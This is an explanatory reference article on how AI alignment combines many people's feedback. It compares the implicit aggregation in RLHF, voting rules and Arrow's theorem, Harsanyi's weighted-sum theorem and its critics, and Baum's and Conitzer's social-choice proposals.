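# Utilitarian weighted sums and social choice methods in pluralistic AI alignment

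## Why combining human feedback requires a choice of rule

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems act in line with human intentions and values. People disagree about how these systems should behave, and pluralistic alignment is an approach that treats this disagreement as something to represent, not as noise. A developer who trains one system on many people's judgments needs an aggregation rule, which is a procedure that turns their preferences into one collective ranking, score or choice. Many such rules exist, and they can give different results for the same people.

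Writers on AI ethics and alignment have drawn on two traditions for rules to combine human feedback. The utilitarian tradition adds up individual utilities with fixed weights, and its best-known formal defence is a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. Social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual preferences or judgments into collective decisions, grew largely out of eighteenth-century French work on voting. Which rules a developer can use depends partly on what the feedback contains, and therefore on how developers collect it.

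### From comparisons to a single reward

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model against a reward learned from human comparisons of its outputs. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, developed it on simulated robots and Atari games. A person watched two clips of the system's behaviour, each a second or two long, and picked the better one. The team asked for comparisons instead of scores because people found comparisons easier to give in some of the tasks. About an hour of comparisons was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, for which it is hard to write a reward by hand.

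Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the method to OpenAI's language model GPT-3. They first trained the model on example answers that people had written, and then went through three steps:

1. Contractors, about 40 in all, ranked between four and nine replies to the same prompt. Each ranking breaks down into pairwise comparisons, so nine replies give 36 of them.
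2. The team fitted a reward model, a neural network that assigns one number to each reply, so that the numbers predicted the contractors' choices.
3. They trained the language model to produce replies with a high reward, with a penalty for drifting too far from the model they had started with.

The second step needs an assumption about how rewards relate to choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952 and which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes as the most common basis for reward models. For two replies x and y with rewards r(x) and r(y), it sets

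P(a person prefers x to y) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x) − r(y)))

The predicted preference depends only on the difference between the two rewards. Equal rewards mean an even chance, a difference of 1.1 means odds of about three to one, and adding 100 to every reward leaves the odds unchanged. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

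This formula is a reasonable description of one person, who has a rough sense of which replies are better and slips now and then, more often when two replies are close. Christiano and colleagues wrote their method for a single human overseer, and they allowed for error by assuming that the overseer answers at random one time in ten. With many people, the formula also has to cover disagreement between them. Suppose three quarters of the choices favour x over y. Everyone may lean mildly towards x and sometimes waver, or three quarters of the people may firmly prefer x while the other quarter just as firmly prefer y. The formula gives a reward gap of 1.1 in both cases.

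The data often do not show which case it is. Ouyang and colleagues' contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, but to save money the team collected only one label for most comparisons. A disputed pair and an uncontroversial one then look alike, because each is a single row with a winner and a loser. Fitting the reward model still settles the dispute, because it gives each reply a single reward. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, call this a "rather intransparent or flawed form of preference aggregation". *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) argues similarly that pooled comparisons yield no neutral "human preference", only a score that depends on the sampling scheme, the model of how people label and the loss function. On that account, direct preference optimisation,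 a popular variant without a separate reward model, has the same problem.

So there is a rule, although nobody chose it as one. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that under idealised conditions this rule is close to the Borda count, a classic voting rule. The paper also warns that the third step can magnify the results of the second. In its idealised solution, training multiplies the odds of one reply against another by e^(β × reward gap), where β is the strength of the optimisation. When β is 50, a reward gap of only 0.1 multiplies the odds by about 148.

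How much the choice of rule matters depends on how much people's preferences differ. Ouyang and colleagues split their contractors into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the choices of the contractors they had learned from with 72.4% accuracy, and those of the left-out group with 69.6%. These contractors evidently shared many preferences, so a single reward probably loses little for such a pool. But the pool was small, mostly English-speaking, and had passed a screening test that partly measured agreement with the researchers. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the average labeller's preference may be the wrong target where people disagree. They suggest giving more weight to members of a minority group when a text affects that group in particular, which would be a different aggregation rule.

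### Three voting rules and 23 voters

A comparison expresses an ordinal preference, meaning it shows which option a person ranks higher but not by how much. Much of voting theory uses the same kind of information. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters and three options, which one can read as 23 annotators and three replies to the same prompt.

| Number of voters | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
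|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

The Borda count gives an option one point for each other option it beats in a voter's ranking, then adds up the points across voters. With three options, a first place is worth two points, a second place one and a last place none. C gets 25 points, B 24 and A 20, so the collective ranking is C, B, A.

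Instant runoff removes the option with the fewest first-place votes and transfers each of those votes to the voter's next choice. C has six first-place votes, A has eight and B has nine, so C drops out. Four of its votes go to A and two to B, and A beats B by 12 votes to 11. The ranking is A, B, C, the reverse of the Borda ranking.

The ranked pairs rule starts from head-to-head contests between options. If 12 of 23 voters prefer A to B, 13 prefer B to C, and 15 prefer C to A, the result is a majority cycle, in which each option loses to another even though every voter's ranking is consistent. The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in 1785. Ranked pairs breaks this one by dropping the narrowest majority, A's one-vote lead over B. The other two majorities give the ranking B, C, A.

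Each option therefore wins under one of the three rules, even though all three treat all voters equally. The rules are anonymous, meaning that the result would stay the same if two voters swapped ballots.

A single reward cannot reproduce the cycle. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the reward gaps from A to B, from B to C and from C back to A must add up to zero, because each reward is added once and subtracted once. To match the voters' actual majorities, the gaps would have to be 0.09, 0.26 and 0.63, which add up to 0.98. Any reward model for these people will therefore go against at least one majority. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) lists several attempts to replace Bradley-Terry for this reason. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) notes that even one person's preferences can form a cycle when different attributes of the replies dominate different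 comparisons.

It is less clear how often cycles occur. If every possible combination of rankings were equally likely, cycles would be common in large groups, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, even small systematic departures from that assumption can make them much rarer. Rules can also pick different winners when there is no cycle. In an example from the same entry, 34% of voters rank x first and everyone else ranks x last. Option x wins if only first choices count, but another option beats each of its rivals head to head.

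### Arrow's theorem

One might hope for a better rule that avoids all such trouble. The economist Kenneth Arrow showed in 1951 that, for rankings, the hope is vain. Earlier writers had mostly examined voting rules one at a time. Arrow instead wrote down conditions that a rule might have to meet and asked which rules meet them. In the version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives, there are five:

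- Unrestricted domain: the rule works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- Social ordering: the result is always a ranking from better to worse, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- Weak Pareto, or unanimity: if everyone prefers x to y, the collective ranking puts x above y.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no one person whose strict preferences always prevail, whatever the others think.
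- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the collective ranking of x and y depends only on how people rank x against y, and on nobody's view of a third option.

Arrow proved that with three or more options no rule meets all five.

Most familiar voting rules fail the last condition, independence. The example of the 23 voters shows how the Borda count fails it. Suppose two of the nine voters who rank B, C, A move A up to second place. Nobody has changed their mind about B and C, yet C falls from 25 points to 23, B stays at 24, and B now ranks above C. In RLHF the options are the replies the model happened to produce, so under such a rule the order of two replies can depend on whether a third was in the batch. Conitzer and colleagues nevertheless take the theorem's general lesson to be that one must weaken independence, because otherwise the rule would give power to a dictator, an oligarchy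 or people with a veto.

The first condition can also be relaxed when preferences have enough structure. Suppose replies lie on a line from most cautious to most permissive, and each person has a favourite point and likes replies less the further they are from it on either side. With an odd number of people, majority voting then always yields a ranking. Some disagreements about AI behaviour may well have this structure. The 23 voters' preferences do not, because each of the three options is somebody's last choice, and the middle option on a line would never be anyone's last choice.

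Arrow's theorem applies only to rankings. A cardinal utility is a numerical scale on which the sizes of differences between options carry meaning. Arrow deliberately excluded such scales, writing that "it seems to make no sense to add the utility of one individual" to that of another. Others, including the economist Amartya Sen, took the theorem to show that rankings alone contain too little information to judge what is better for a society. If utilities exist and are comparable between people, adding them gives a complete ranking without cycles, respects unanimity and has no dictator. It also satisfies a version of independence for utilities, because the totals for A and B do not depend on anyone's opinion of C. The theorem is therefore no objection to adding utilities, but the utilities are difficult to obtain.

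### Adding utilities to the same rankings

The 23 rankings are compatible with many different utilities. Conitzer and colleagues give only the rankings, so the utilities below are this reference's own illustration. Suppose each voter's first choice is worth 1, the last choice 0 and the second choice an unspecified value v. If v is the same for everyone, the totals are 8 + 4v for A, 9 + 6v for B and 6 + 13v for C.

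| Value of the second choice | A | B | C | Highest total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 for everyone | 8.4 | 9.6 | 7.3 | B |
| 0.5 for everyone | 10 | 12 | 12.5 | C |
| 0.9 for everyone | 11.6 | 14.4 | 17.7 | C |
| 0.9 for the four voters who rank C, A, B; 0.1 for the rest | 11.6 | 9.6 | 7.3 | A |

When second choices are worth almost nothing, B has the highest total because it has the most first places. C overtakes B once v passes 3/7, or about 0.43, because 13 of the 23 voters have C as their second choice. A cannot have the highest total if v is the same for everyone. A wins in the last row, where four people whose favourite is C would be almost as happy with A.

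The totals in the row for 0.5 are half the Borda scores. The Borda count therefore agrees with the utilitarian sum when people value their second choice halfway between their best and their worst. It may disagree when they value it differently. At 0.1, for example, the Borda winner, C, has the lowest total.

If the 23 people answer every comparison according to their rankings, all four rows produce the same feedback. The same rankings are consistent with three different utilitarian winners, and collecting more comparisons of this kind would not distinguish between them.

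Running every scale from 0 to 1 also assumes that the question matters equally to everyone. In the first row, B is ahead. If the eight voters who put A first care a fifth more than the others, their scales run from 0 to 1.2. A's total then rises to 10.0 and B's only to 9.68, so A wins, again without a change in anyone's ranking.

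## The weighted sum: Harsanyi's theorem and its use in alignment

Earlier utilitarians such as John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick took it for granted that one should add up people's utilities. According to Gustafsson and Kowalczyk's *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, Harsanyi finally gave compelling arguments for doing so. In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955), he derived a weighted sum of utilities from assumptions about how people and groups should choose under risk.

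The theorem is about lotteries. A lottery is any option with an uncertain result, such as a 70% chance of x and a 30% chance of z. There are three premises:

- Each person's preferences over lotteries satisfy the expected-utility axioms of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. The person can rank any two lotteries, without cycles. Mixing both with the same third lottery leaves their order unchanged (independence), and very small changes in probability never reverse a strict preference (continuity).
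- The collective's preferences satisfy the same axioms.
- If every person is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the collective. Economists call this condition Pareto indifference.

Anyone who satisfies the axioms ranks lotteries by expected utility, on a scale that is unique once we choose a zero and a unit. If x is worth 1 to Alice and z is worth 0, and she is indifferent between getting y for certain and a lottery with a 70% chance of x and a 30% chance of z, then y is worth 0.7 to her. These utilities are cardinal, and we infer them from her choices between risky options.

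Collective utility must then be a weighted sum of individual utilities, w1U1 + ... + wnUn, plus a constant that doesn't affect the ranking. The weights are the same for every outcome. With Pareto indifference alone, some weights may be zero or negative. Pitis (2023) prefers this weaker condition in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* because it lets the collective go against a sociopath's preferences. A stronger Pareto condition makes all the weights positive.

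### A proof for two people

Each lottery corresponds to a point whose coordinates are Alice's and Bob's expected utilities. If two lotteries correspond to the same point, Alice and Bob are each indifferent between them, so by Pareto indifference the collective is too. Collective utility therefore depends only on these two coordinates.

When a coin toss decides between two lotteries, its point lies halfway between their two points. The collective also follows the expected-utility axioms, so its utility for the coin toss lies halfway between its utilities for the two lotteries. Other odds shift the point and the utility in the same proportion. The collective's utility must therefore form a plane over the two coordinates, with the formula w1U1 + w2U2 plus a constant.

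Suppose outcome O is worth 0 to Alice, Bob and the collective. Outcome P is worth 1 to Alice, 0 to Bob and 0.6 to the collective, while Q is worth 0 to Alice, 1 to Bob and 0.4 to the collective. A fourth outcome, R, is worth 0.5 to Alice and 0.3 to Bob. A lottery with a 50% chance of P, 30% of Q and 20% of O gives each of them the same expected utility as R. The lottery's collective utility is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.42, so R must also be worth 0.42 to the collective.

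### Where the weights come from

The theorem does not specify the values of the weights, which also depend on the units of each person's utility. If one doubles all of Alice's utilities and halves her weight, the collective ranking stays the same. "Equal weights" therefore has no definite meaning until someone has chosen a unit for each person.

Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey (2024), in *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis*, show how much the result depends on this. Two groups of equal size choose between a and b, and b is worth 0 to everyone. In the first group, 90% value a at 1 and the rest at −1, for an average of 0.8. In the second group, 30% value a at 1 and 70% at −1, for an average of −0.4. With equal weights, a wins. If the second group's feelings are three times as intense, its average becomes −1.2 and b wins, even though nobody's individual choices change,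 as with the 23 voters.

Harsanyi had a separate argument for equal weights. He considered an observer who must rank societies without knowing which member they will be, and who has an equal chance of being each of them. In a society with n members, the observer's expected utility is the sum of the members' utilities divided by n, so a rational observer maximises the average. The blog post *Harsanyi's simple “proof” of utilitarianism* notes that Harsanyi thought this required no additional ethical postulates. But the observer has to compare being Alice in one society with being Bob in another, so the argument for equal weights assumes a common scale for their utilities and does not supply one.

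One can also impose a scale. Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, add axioms to Harsanyi's that lead to equal weights on everyone's utilities, with each person's utility scaled from 0 for their worst option to 1 for their best. The result depends on which options count. In an example they borrow, four children get 1,001 toys each under x and 1,000 each under y, while a fifth child dies under x and recovers under y. If only x and y count, each child's scale runs from one to the other, and x wins by four to one. If each of the other four children's scales also covers outcomes in which that child dies, an extra toy adds almost nothing to the child's utility, and y wins. Peitler and Schlag derive both versions, from different axioms.

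The same choice arises in applied work. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) represents each stakeholder by a list of weights on features of an outcome, scales the lists to the same geometric length and averages them. The paper notes that averaging requires a common normalisation, and that each list could instead be scaled to sum to one. The choice changes how much influence each stakeholder has on the average. Someone who cares equally about two features gets weights of 0.71 and 0.71 under the first method and 0.5 and 0.5 under the second, while someone who cares about only one feature gets a weight of 1 under both.

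Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey avoid units of utility by averaging choices. In their example, 90% of one group and 30% of the other would choose option a, so the planner chooses a with probability 0.6. The drawback is that the planner ignores how strongly people feel, even where it is obvious, and picks option b 40% of the time.

### Who relies on the theorem

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) observes that alignment researchers who defend preference aggregation usually appeal to Harsanyi's theorem, and less often to utilitarian ethics itself. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) cites the theorem to justify average utility as the target of RLHF. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) cites it only to restrict attention to weighted sums, and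 leaves the weights open.

Aouad and colleagues admit in a footnote that their utilities are over fixed outcomes, whereas the theorem requires utilities over lotteries. This difference matters more than a footnote suggests. Annotators compare finished replies, and nobody asks them whether they would take one reply for certain over a gamble between two others. The Bradley-Terry model instead derives its utility scale from how consistently people choose. If Alice picks x over y 95% of the time and Bob picks y over x 75% of the time, her estimated utility gap is 2.9 and his is 1.1, so an equal-weight sum favours x. Alice may care more, or Bob may care just as much but find the replies harder to tell apart. Harsanyi's theorem gives no reason to add these utilities unless their scale matches the one that lotteries would reveal.

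### When people disagree about the facts

The proof also assumed that everyone uses the same probabilities. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) examines the case where people's probabilities differ. In its example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Neither cares about the cake's colour, but Alice is 90% sure it will be red, and Bob is 90% sure it will be green.

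An even split gives Alice and Bob 20 each. If the robot instead gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this bet. But a robot that looks at the cake and then maximises a sum with fixed weights will not carry out the bet. With equal weights it always splits the cake, because that totals 40 rather than 30, and with very unequal weights it always gives the whole cake to the same person.

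A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy is better for one person without being worse for another. Critch and Russell prove that an agent with such a policy must multiply each person's weight by the probability that person had assigned to what then happened. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake is red, the weights become 0.9 to 0.1. Giving Alice everything now scores 27 and splitting scores 20, so the robot honours the bet. When people's beliefs agree, all weights change by the same factor, so their ratios stay fixed and Harsanyi's weighted sum is a special case.

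These shifts compound, so after ten independent events of this kind that all turn out as Alice expected, her weight is about 3.5 billion times Bob's. Critch and Russell were thinking of parties, such as states, that might share an AI system instead of racing to build their own. The scheme appeals to such parties because each expects to gain from it. It is much less attractive for a system that serves the public, because people with mistaken beliefs about medicine, for example, would lose nearly all influence over how the system behaves.

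Pitis suggests using one set of probabilities for everyone, such as the system's own. If the robot assigns red and green equal probability, it values the bet at only 15 for each person and splits the cake. This overrides Alice and Bob's shared preference for the bet, because by the robot's probabilities at least one of them is wrong. Peitler and Schlag cite proofs by the economist Philippe Mongin that a collective cannot in general both respect unanimity and maximise expected utility by its own probabilities when its members differ in both tastes and beliefs.

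### Differing time preferences

Pitis finds a similar problem when people discount the future at different rates. In the paper's example, one objective is play, worth 0.5 each day, with each later day counting half as much as the day before. The other is work, worth 0.3 each day, with a discount factor of 0.9. Adding the two gives these totals:

| Plan | Total value |
|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 |
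| Always work | 3.00 |
| Play one day, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play two days, then always work | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow. But the calculation gives the same answer tomorrow, so an agent that repeats it each day plays forever, which is the worst plan in the table. Pitis proves that no fixed weights solve this in general if the agent must also stick to its plans.

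The remedy is to multiply each weight by its discount factor as time passes. After one day of play, the weights are 0.5 for play and 0.9 for work. Starting work at once is then worth 2.70 and playing for another day first is worth 2.68, so the agent starts work. However, if the two objectives belong to two people, the more patient person's weight gradually comes to dominate. After ten days it is about 357 times the other's. Pitis therefore also considers letting old weights fade, which makes the agent somewhat less consistent. These issues would matter for an agent that acts for several people over months, but they matter little for a model that answers single questions.

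### Imperfect preferences and near-unanimity

Actual people do not satisfy the expected-utility axioms. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues list framing effects and loss aversion, and stress that people often cannot compare two options. Kurata and Nakamura (2026), in *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk*, extend the theorem to people who cannot compare some options. They give each person a set of utility functions, and a person prefers one lottery to another only if every function in their set ranks it higher. The collective has a set of utility functions too. Under a suitable Pareto condition, for any choice of one function per person, the collective's set contains a weighted sum of those functions. The collective may therefore have many weighted sums, and it cannot rank two lotteries when different sums rank them differently.

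Small violations of the Pareto condition move collective utility only slightly away from a weighted sum. In *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation*, Nascimento (2026) lets the collective rate x below y by up to ε even when everyone finds x at least as good as y. Some weighted sum of individual utilities then stays within ε/2 of collective utility for every option. On a scale from 0 to 1, violations of up to 0.1 therefore keep the two within 0.05 of each other. This is reassuring for systems that respect unanimity only roughly. But Nascimento assumes that the expected-utility axioms hold exactly, so the result gives no such reassurance about people who violate them.

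### Does the sum measure welfare?

The economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark accepted the mathematics of Harsanyi's theorem but questioned whether it was relevant to utilitarianism. Harsanyi's utilities represent preferences between lotteries, and they may differ from the welfare that utilitarians want to add up.

Suppose each person's utility is the square root of their welfare, because they dislike risk. Welfare levels of 0, 25 and 100 then correspond to utilities of 0, 5 and 10. If Alice and Bob both have a welfare of 25, their utilities add up to 10. If Alice has 100 and Bob has 0, their utilities also add up to 10. Harsanyi's collective is indifferent between the two cases, although total welfare is 50 in the first and 100 in the second. The theorem's premises all hold, but the collective does not maximise total welfare.

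A defender can reply that no other cardinal scale of welfare is available, and that the risks people will take for something are good evidence of how much it matters to them. On that view, the square root in the example is unfounded, because nobody could say what "a welfare of 25" means without referring to such choices. This is a reasonable philosophical claim about welfare, but the theorem does not prove it. Alignment papers that cite Harsanyi to support claims about "social welfare" also rely on this claim.

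### Indifference to distribution

Even if utility measures welfare, the sum does not depend on how welfare is distributed. Giving everyone a utility of 2 is as good, by this measure, as giving half the people 3 and the other half 1. Utilitarians often reply that money and other goods bring less utility the more of them a person has, so the sum is higher when they are shared roughly equally. This supports equal resources, but it does not answer the objection that the people at 1 have a complaint.

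Nash welfare multiplies utilities instead of adding them, so it favours an equal split of the same total. For two people, utilities of 2 and 2 give a product of 4, while 3 and 1 give only 3. It needs a zero point for each person but no common unit, because tripling one person's utilities triples every product and leaves the ranking unchanged. A problem arises when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose a coin toss decides who gets 3 and who gets 1, and the alternative is 1.9 for each person for certain. Both people prefer the coin toss, which gives each an expected utility of 2. But its product is 3 whichever way the coin lands, against 3.61 for the certain option, so a collective that maximises the expected product chooses the option neither person prefers. If it multiplies the expected utilities instead, it values the coin toss at 4 and agrees with both people, but it violates the expected-utility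 axioms because it values the toss above either of its results.

Perhaps the collective's preferences should violate the expected-utility axioms. The economist Peter Diamond argued in 1967 that if only one of two people can have something, tossing a coin is fairer than giving it to one of them outright. An equal-weight sum gives both options the same value if the two people would benefit equally. Harsanyi's defenders can count "lost after a fair chance" as a different outcome from "never had a chance", but then the fairness has to count as part of somebody's utility.

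Wojtowicz and colleagues take a more practical approach, maximising a weighted sum subject to limits on how much any individual or group may lose. Protecting the worst-off person is a special case. Such a limit in effect raises the weight of the people it protects. The size of the increase depends on the available options, so the weights are no longer fixed, as they are in Harsanyi's theorem.

### Negotiated norms instead of a sum

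Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that even someone who accepts Harsanyi's ideal should often use a different rule in practice, because the data developers collect seldom measure the utilities that the theorem adds up. Most users may say they would enjoy a model that can generate copyrighted short stories, for example. Adding up their answers might measure their immediate enjoyment, but it leaves out legal and moral considerations, and a veto for copyright holders might serve everyone better. If most annotators fail to notice some form of discrimination, an equal-weight sum trains the model to miss it too. Asking the people most directly affected, or giving all the weight to whoever objects most strongly, may then produce better judgments, partly because those people know more about the harm.

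This argument is compatible with utilitarianism, which can recommend any procedure that leads to good results. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also reject aggregate preferences as the goal itself. They doubt that utilities can be compared between people, and think optimising for all of humanity is computationally intractable. They don't expect any developer to build a truly impartial system, since developers answer to investors and governments. They propose a contractualist alternative, based on terms that the people affected could accept. Each kind of AI system would follow norms negotiated for its role, as self-driving cars follow the rules of the road. Within those norms, different systems could serve different people and values.

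The weakness of negotiation is that it may not produce an agreement, whereas a weighted sum always yields an answer once its weights are set. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that systems can follow norms that people would hypothetically agree to. If a system hardly affects outsiders, each party can run its own. They concede that disagreement is dangerous when a system does affect outsiders, but hope that people will at least settle on minimal safety standards. They also think it is far easier to agree on norms than on a scale for comparing everybody's preferences.

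That last point is strong, given how much depends on the choice of units. The appeal to hypothetical agreement is weaker. Predicting what people would agree to requires a theory of bargaining, and these theories differ about what counts as a fair result and a fair starting point. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues lean towards norms that nobody could reasonably reject, but they leave the conditions of fair agreement largely open, so a developer would still have to choose a rule. Separate systems help only if people can have them, and a company that offers one model to everyone must give it some default behaviour. People who agree on a broad norm, such as that an assistant should avoid harmful language, will still disagree about particular replies, and the developer again has to combine annotators' ratings of those replies.

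## The social choice approach: Baum's three decisions and Conitzer's proposals

Before a developer combines annotators' ratings, somebody has decided which people to ask and what to ask them. Seth Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that these earlier decisions are ethical too, and that no designer can avoid them. The paper went online in 2017, five years before Ouyang and colleagues applied RLHF to GPT-3, and it examines two older ideas about how an AI system should get its values. Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed the first, coherent extrapolated volition, in 2004 for a superintelligent system, which would work out what people would want if they were as intelligent as it is. In the second, "bottom-up" ethics, a system learns from the people it deals with, roughly as a child does. Baum points out that both must turn many people's views into one, so both are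 forms of social choice, but their proponents had hardly discussed the subject.

Designers may like social choice schemes because they think it unfair to impose their own values on everyone, would rather not think about ethics, or expect a crowd to judge better than they do. Baum sets the last reason aside because calling the crowd's judgment "better" presupposes a standard that does not come from the crowd. Baum answers the other two by arguing that society has no single aggregate view for a system to discover. The result depends on decisions about standing (whose views count), measurement (how to identify those views) and aggregation (how to combine them).

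### Standing, measurement and aggregation

Baum's main example of standing, or whose views count, is future generations. A self-driving car can travel fast, which suits its passengers, or save energy, which suits almost everyone else. People born in the next century will live with the emissions, and future people could vastly outnumber those alive today, but their views count only if the designers include them from the start. A vote cannot settle who has standing, because somebody must first decide who may vote. Women in the United States, for instance, first got the vote when men voted to give it to them.

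Future people cannot answer a questionnaire, so someone would have to answer for them. Even living people's values are hard to measure. Baum cites a review of 41 studies of how much people discount future gains and losses, which found annual rates from −6% to infinity. At −6%, a benefit ten years away counts for 1.86 times as much as the same benefit today, and at an infinite rate it counts for nothing. Much of the variation seems to come from how researchers measured the rates. Similarly, if an environmentalist drives fast, a car that learns her values from her driving will learn different ones than if it uses her answers about how people ought to drive.

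Baum's example for aggregation is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016. Tay learned from the users who talked to it, and a vocal minority taught it to be obscene. In effect, every message was a vote, so the most active users had the most votes. Baum suspects that one vote per person would have worked better, though nothing indicates that Microsoft had bottom-up ethics in mind. Pooled RLHF data can have a milder version of this problem, because an annotator who labels 5,000 comparisons has far more influence on the reward model than one who labels 100.

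### Strength of preference

Baum also discusses majority cycles and suggests that one way to resolve them is to consider how strong people's preferences are. Suppose Xavier ranks three options A, B, C, while Yasmin ranks them B, C, A and Zoe ranks them C, A, B. If Xavier and Yasmin only slightly prefer B to C, and Zoe strongly prefers C, then C may be the best choice. For illustration, let Xavier value A, B and C at 1, 0.1 and 0, Yasmin at 0, 1 and 0.9, and Zoe at 0.1, 0 and 1. The totals are 1.1 for A, 1.1 for B and 1.9 for C. This is a utilitarian sum, although Baum does not call it one.

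Summing people's values has two drawbacks. First, the designers must measure the strength of people's preferences as well as their order, on a scale that allows comparison between people. Second, some people hold "protected" values, which they refuse to trade for anything else. One person may believe that heavy pollution is always wrong, and another that nobody may ever restrict how people drive. If both values have infinite strength, their sum is undefined. Protected values also conflict with Harsanyi's continuity premise, which rules out any outcome so bad that no chance of it, however small, is worth taking for an ordinary gain.

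Baum objects that a designer who insists every value has finite strength distorts the views of people who hold protected values. This distortion may be smaller than it looks, because many people who say that no amount of money is worth a life still drive to the shops, accepting a small risk of killing someone for a modest convenience.

### Do these decisions matter more than the choice of social choice?

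Baum concludes that designers should concentrate on standing, measurement and aggregation, and worry less about whether to use social choice, because building in an ethical theory such as utilitarianism raises similar questions. A car would probably save energy whether it was designed to count future people's views or their welfare. If AI systems themselves count, copies of them could dominate a vote as easily as a sum of welfare, since people can make copies without limit.

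These examples make a good case for Baum's claim that decisions about standing can matter more than the choice of framework. The example of the 23 voters does the same for decisions about aggregation, since the same ballots elected a different option under each rule. But in Baum's examples, people want roughly what is good for themselves and others. The paper also quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's worry that large parts of humanity may have "base or evil preferences". If they do, a vote and a utilitarian theory could recommend very different things even when both include the same people, so these design decisions do not always matter more than the choice of framework.

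Social choice also reduces how much the designers impose, an advantage Baum grants only grudgingly. Designers who give each person one vote often don't know what the voters will decide, while building in a theory settles much of the answer beforehand.

That defence is weaker if designers can predict the result. Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, observes that they could list the ethically defensible procedures, work out which one favours their own preferences and pick that. Outsiders can also interfere, and they need not touch the system to do it. Baum defines manipulation broadly, as any action that changes society's aggregate values in a way that suits whoever takes it, and gives examples for each decision:

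| Decision | Through the system's design | Through the society it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Standing | Count only allies | Kill rivals |
| Measurement | Ask loaded questions | Force rivals to assimilate |
| Aggregation | Draw favourable voting districts | No example |

If a system follows the combined values of everyone alive, a group can kill all its opponents without breaking the system's rules, and the system will then adopt the group's values. Baum imagines one country that builds such a system and another that invests in weapons and then attacks so that only its own people's values count. Past killings have a similar effect. Baum argues that a global vote might give more weight to nature and future generations if the genocide of Indigenous peoples had not happened.

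A ban on all influence of this kind would also rule out the campaign for women's suffrage, which changed who counted, and the teaching of ethics, which changes what people value. Designers therefore need a standard that separates good influence from bad. Baum argues that this standard cannot come from society's aggregate values, because the standard helps to determine those values. In the example, the survivors might well approve of the killings.

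Baum acknowledges that AI systems based on social choice were still rare in 2024 and mostly served research, so the evidence about excluding people comes from elections and history. The milder forms of exclusion are closer to current AI practice. For example, OpenAI screened contractors partly by how much they agreed with its researchers, which affected whose views counted, whatever the test's purpose. Adding utilities doesn't solve the problem, because if some people are killed, a sum over the survivors also leaves them out. A utilitarian can count what the victims lost, but that means giving standing to the dead.

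### Conitzer and colleagues' proposals

Conitzer and colleagues agree that developers face such choices and argue that social choice theory is the field best suited to guide them. Their position paper came out of a December 2023 workshop in Berkeley. They expect the approach to make systems fairer, catch mistakes that a narrower group would miss, and win wider acceptance. They propose adding an explicit aggregation rule at one of several points in training.

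The earliest point at which preferences can be combined is before reward learning. In Conitzer and colleagues' simplified version of standard RLHF, one person ranks the replies to each prompt. They would instead have a jury rank the replies, combine the rankings with a chosen voting rule, and train the reward model on the result. The developer then knows which rule settled the jurors' disagreements. This costs more because every prompt needs several annotators. The collective ranking also omits the size of the majority, so the reward model can receive the same training data whether a reply wins by one vote or unanimously.

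The next proposal combines ratings after a model has learned to predict them. It has four steps:

1. Train a model to predict the rating that a particular evaluator would give a reply, based on features of that evaluator.
2. Draw a large sample of evaluator profiles that represents everyone the system will affect.
3. Predict each profile's rating of the reply, and combine the ratings with a cardinal welfare function W, which turns many numbers into one.
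4. Use the result as the reward.

Sampling profiles to match the user population can correct for an unrepresentative pool of annotators. If 80% of the annotators come from one region but only half the users do, the developer can draw half the profiles from that region and half from elsewhere. But the predictions may be poor for groups that supplied little feedback, and Conitzer and colleagues hope for accuracy only when evaluators and prompts resemble those in training.

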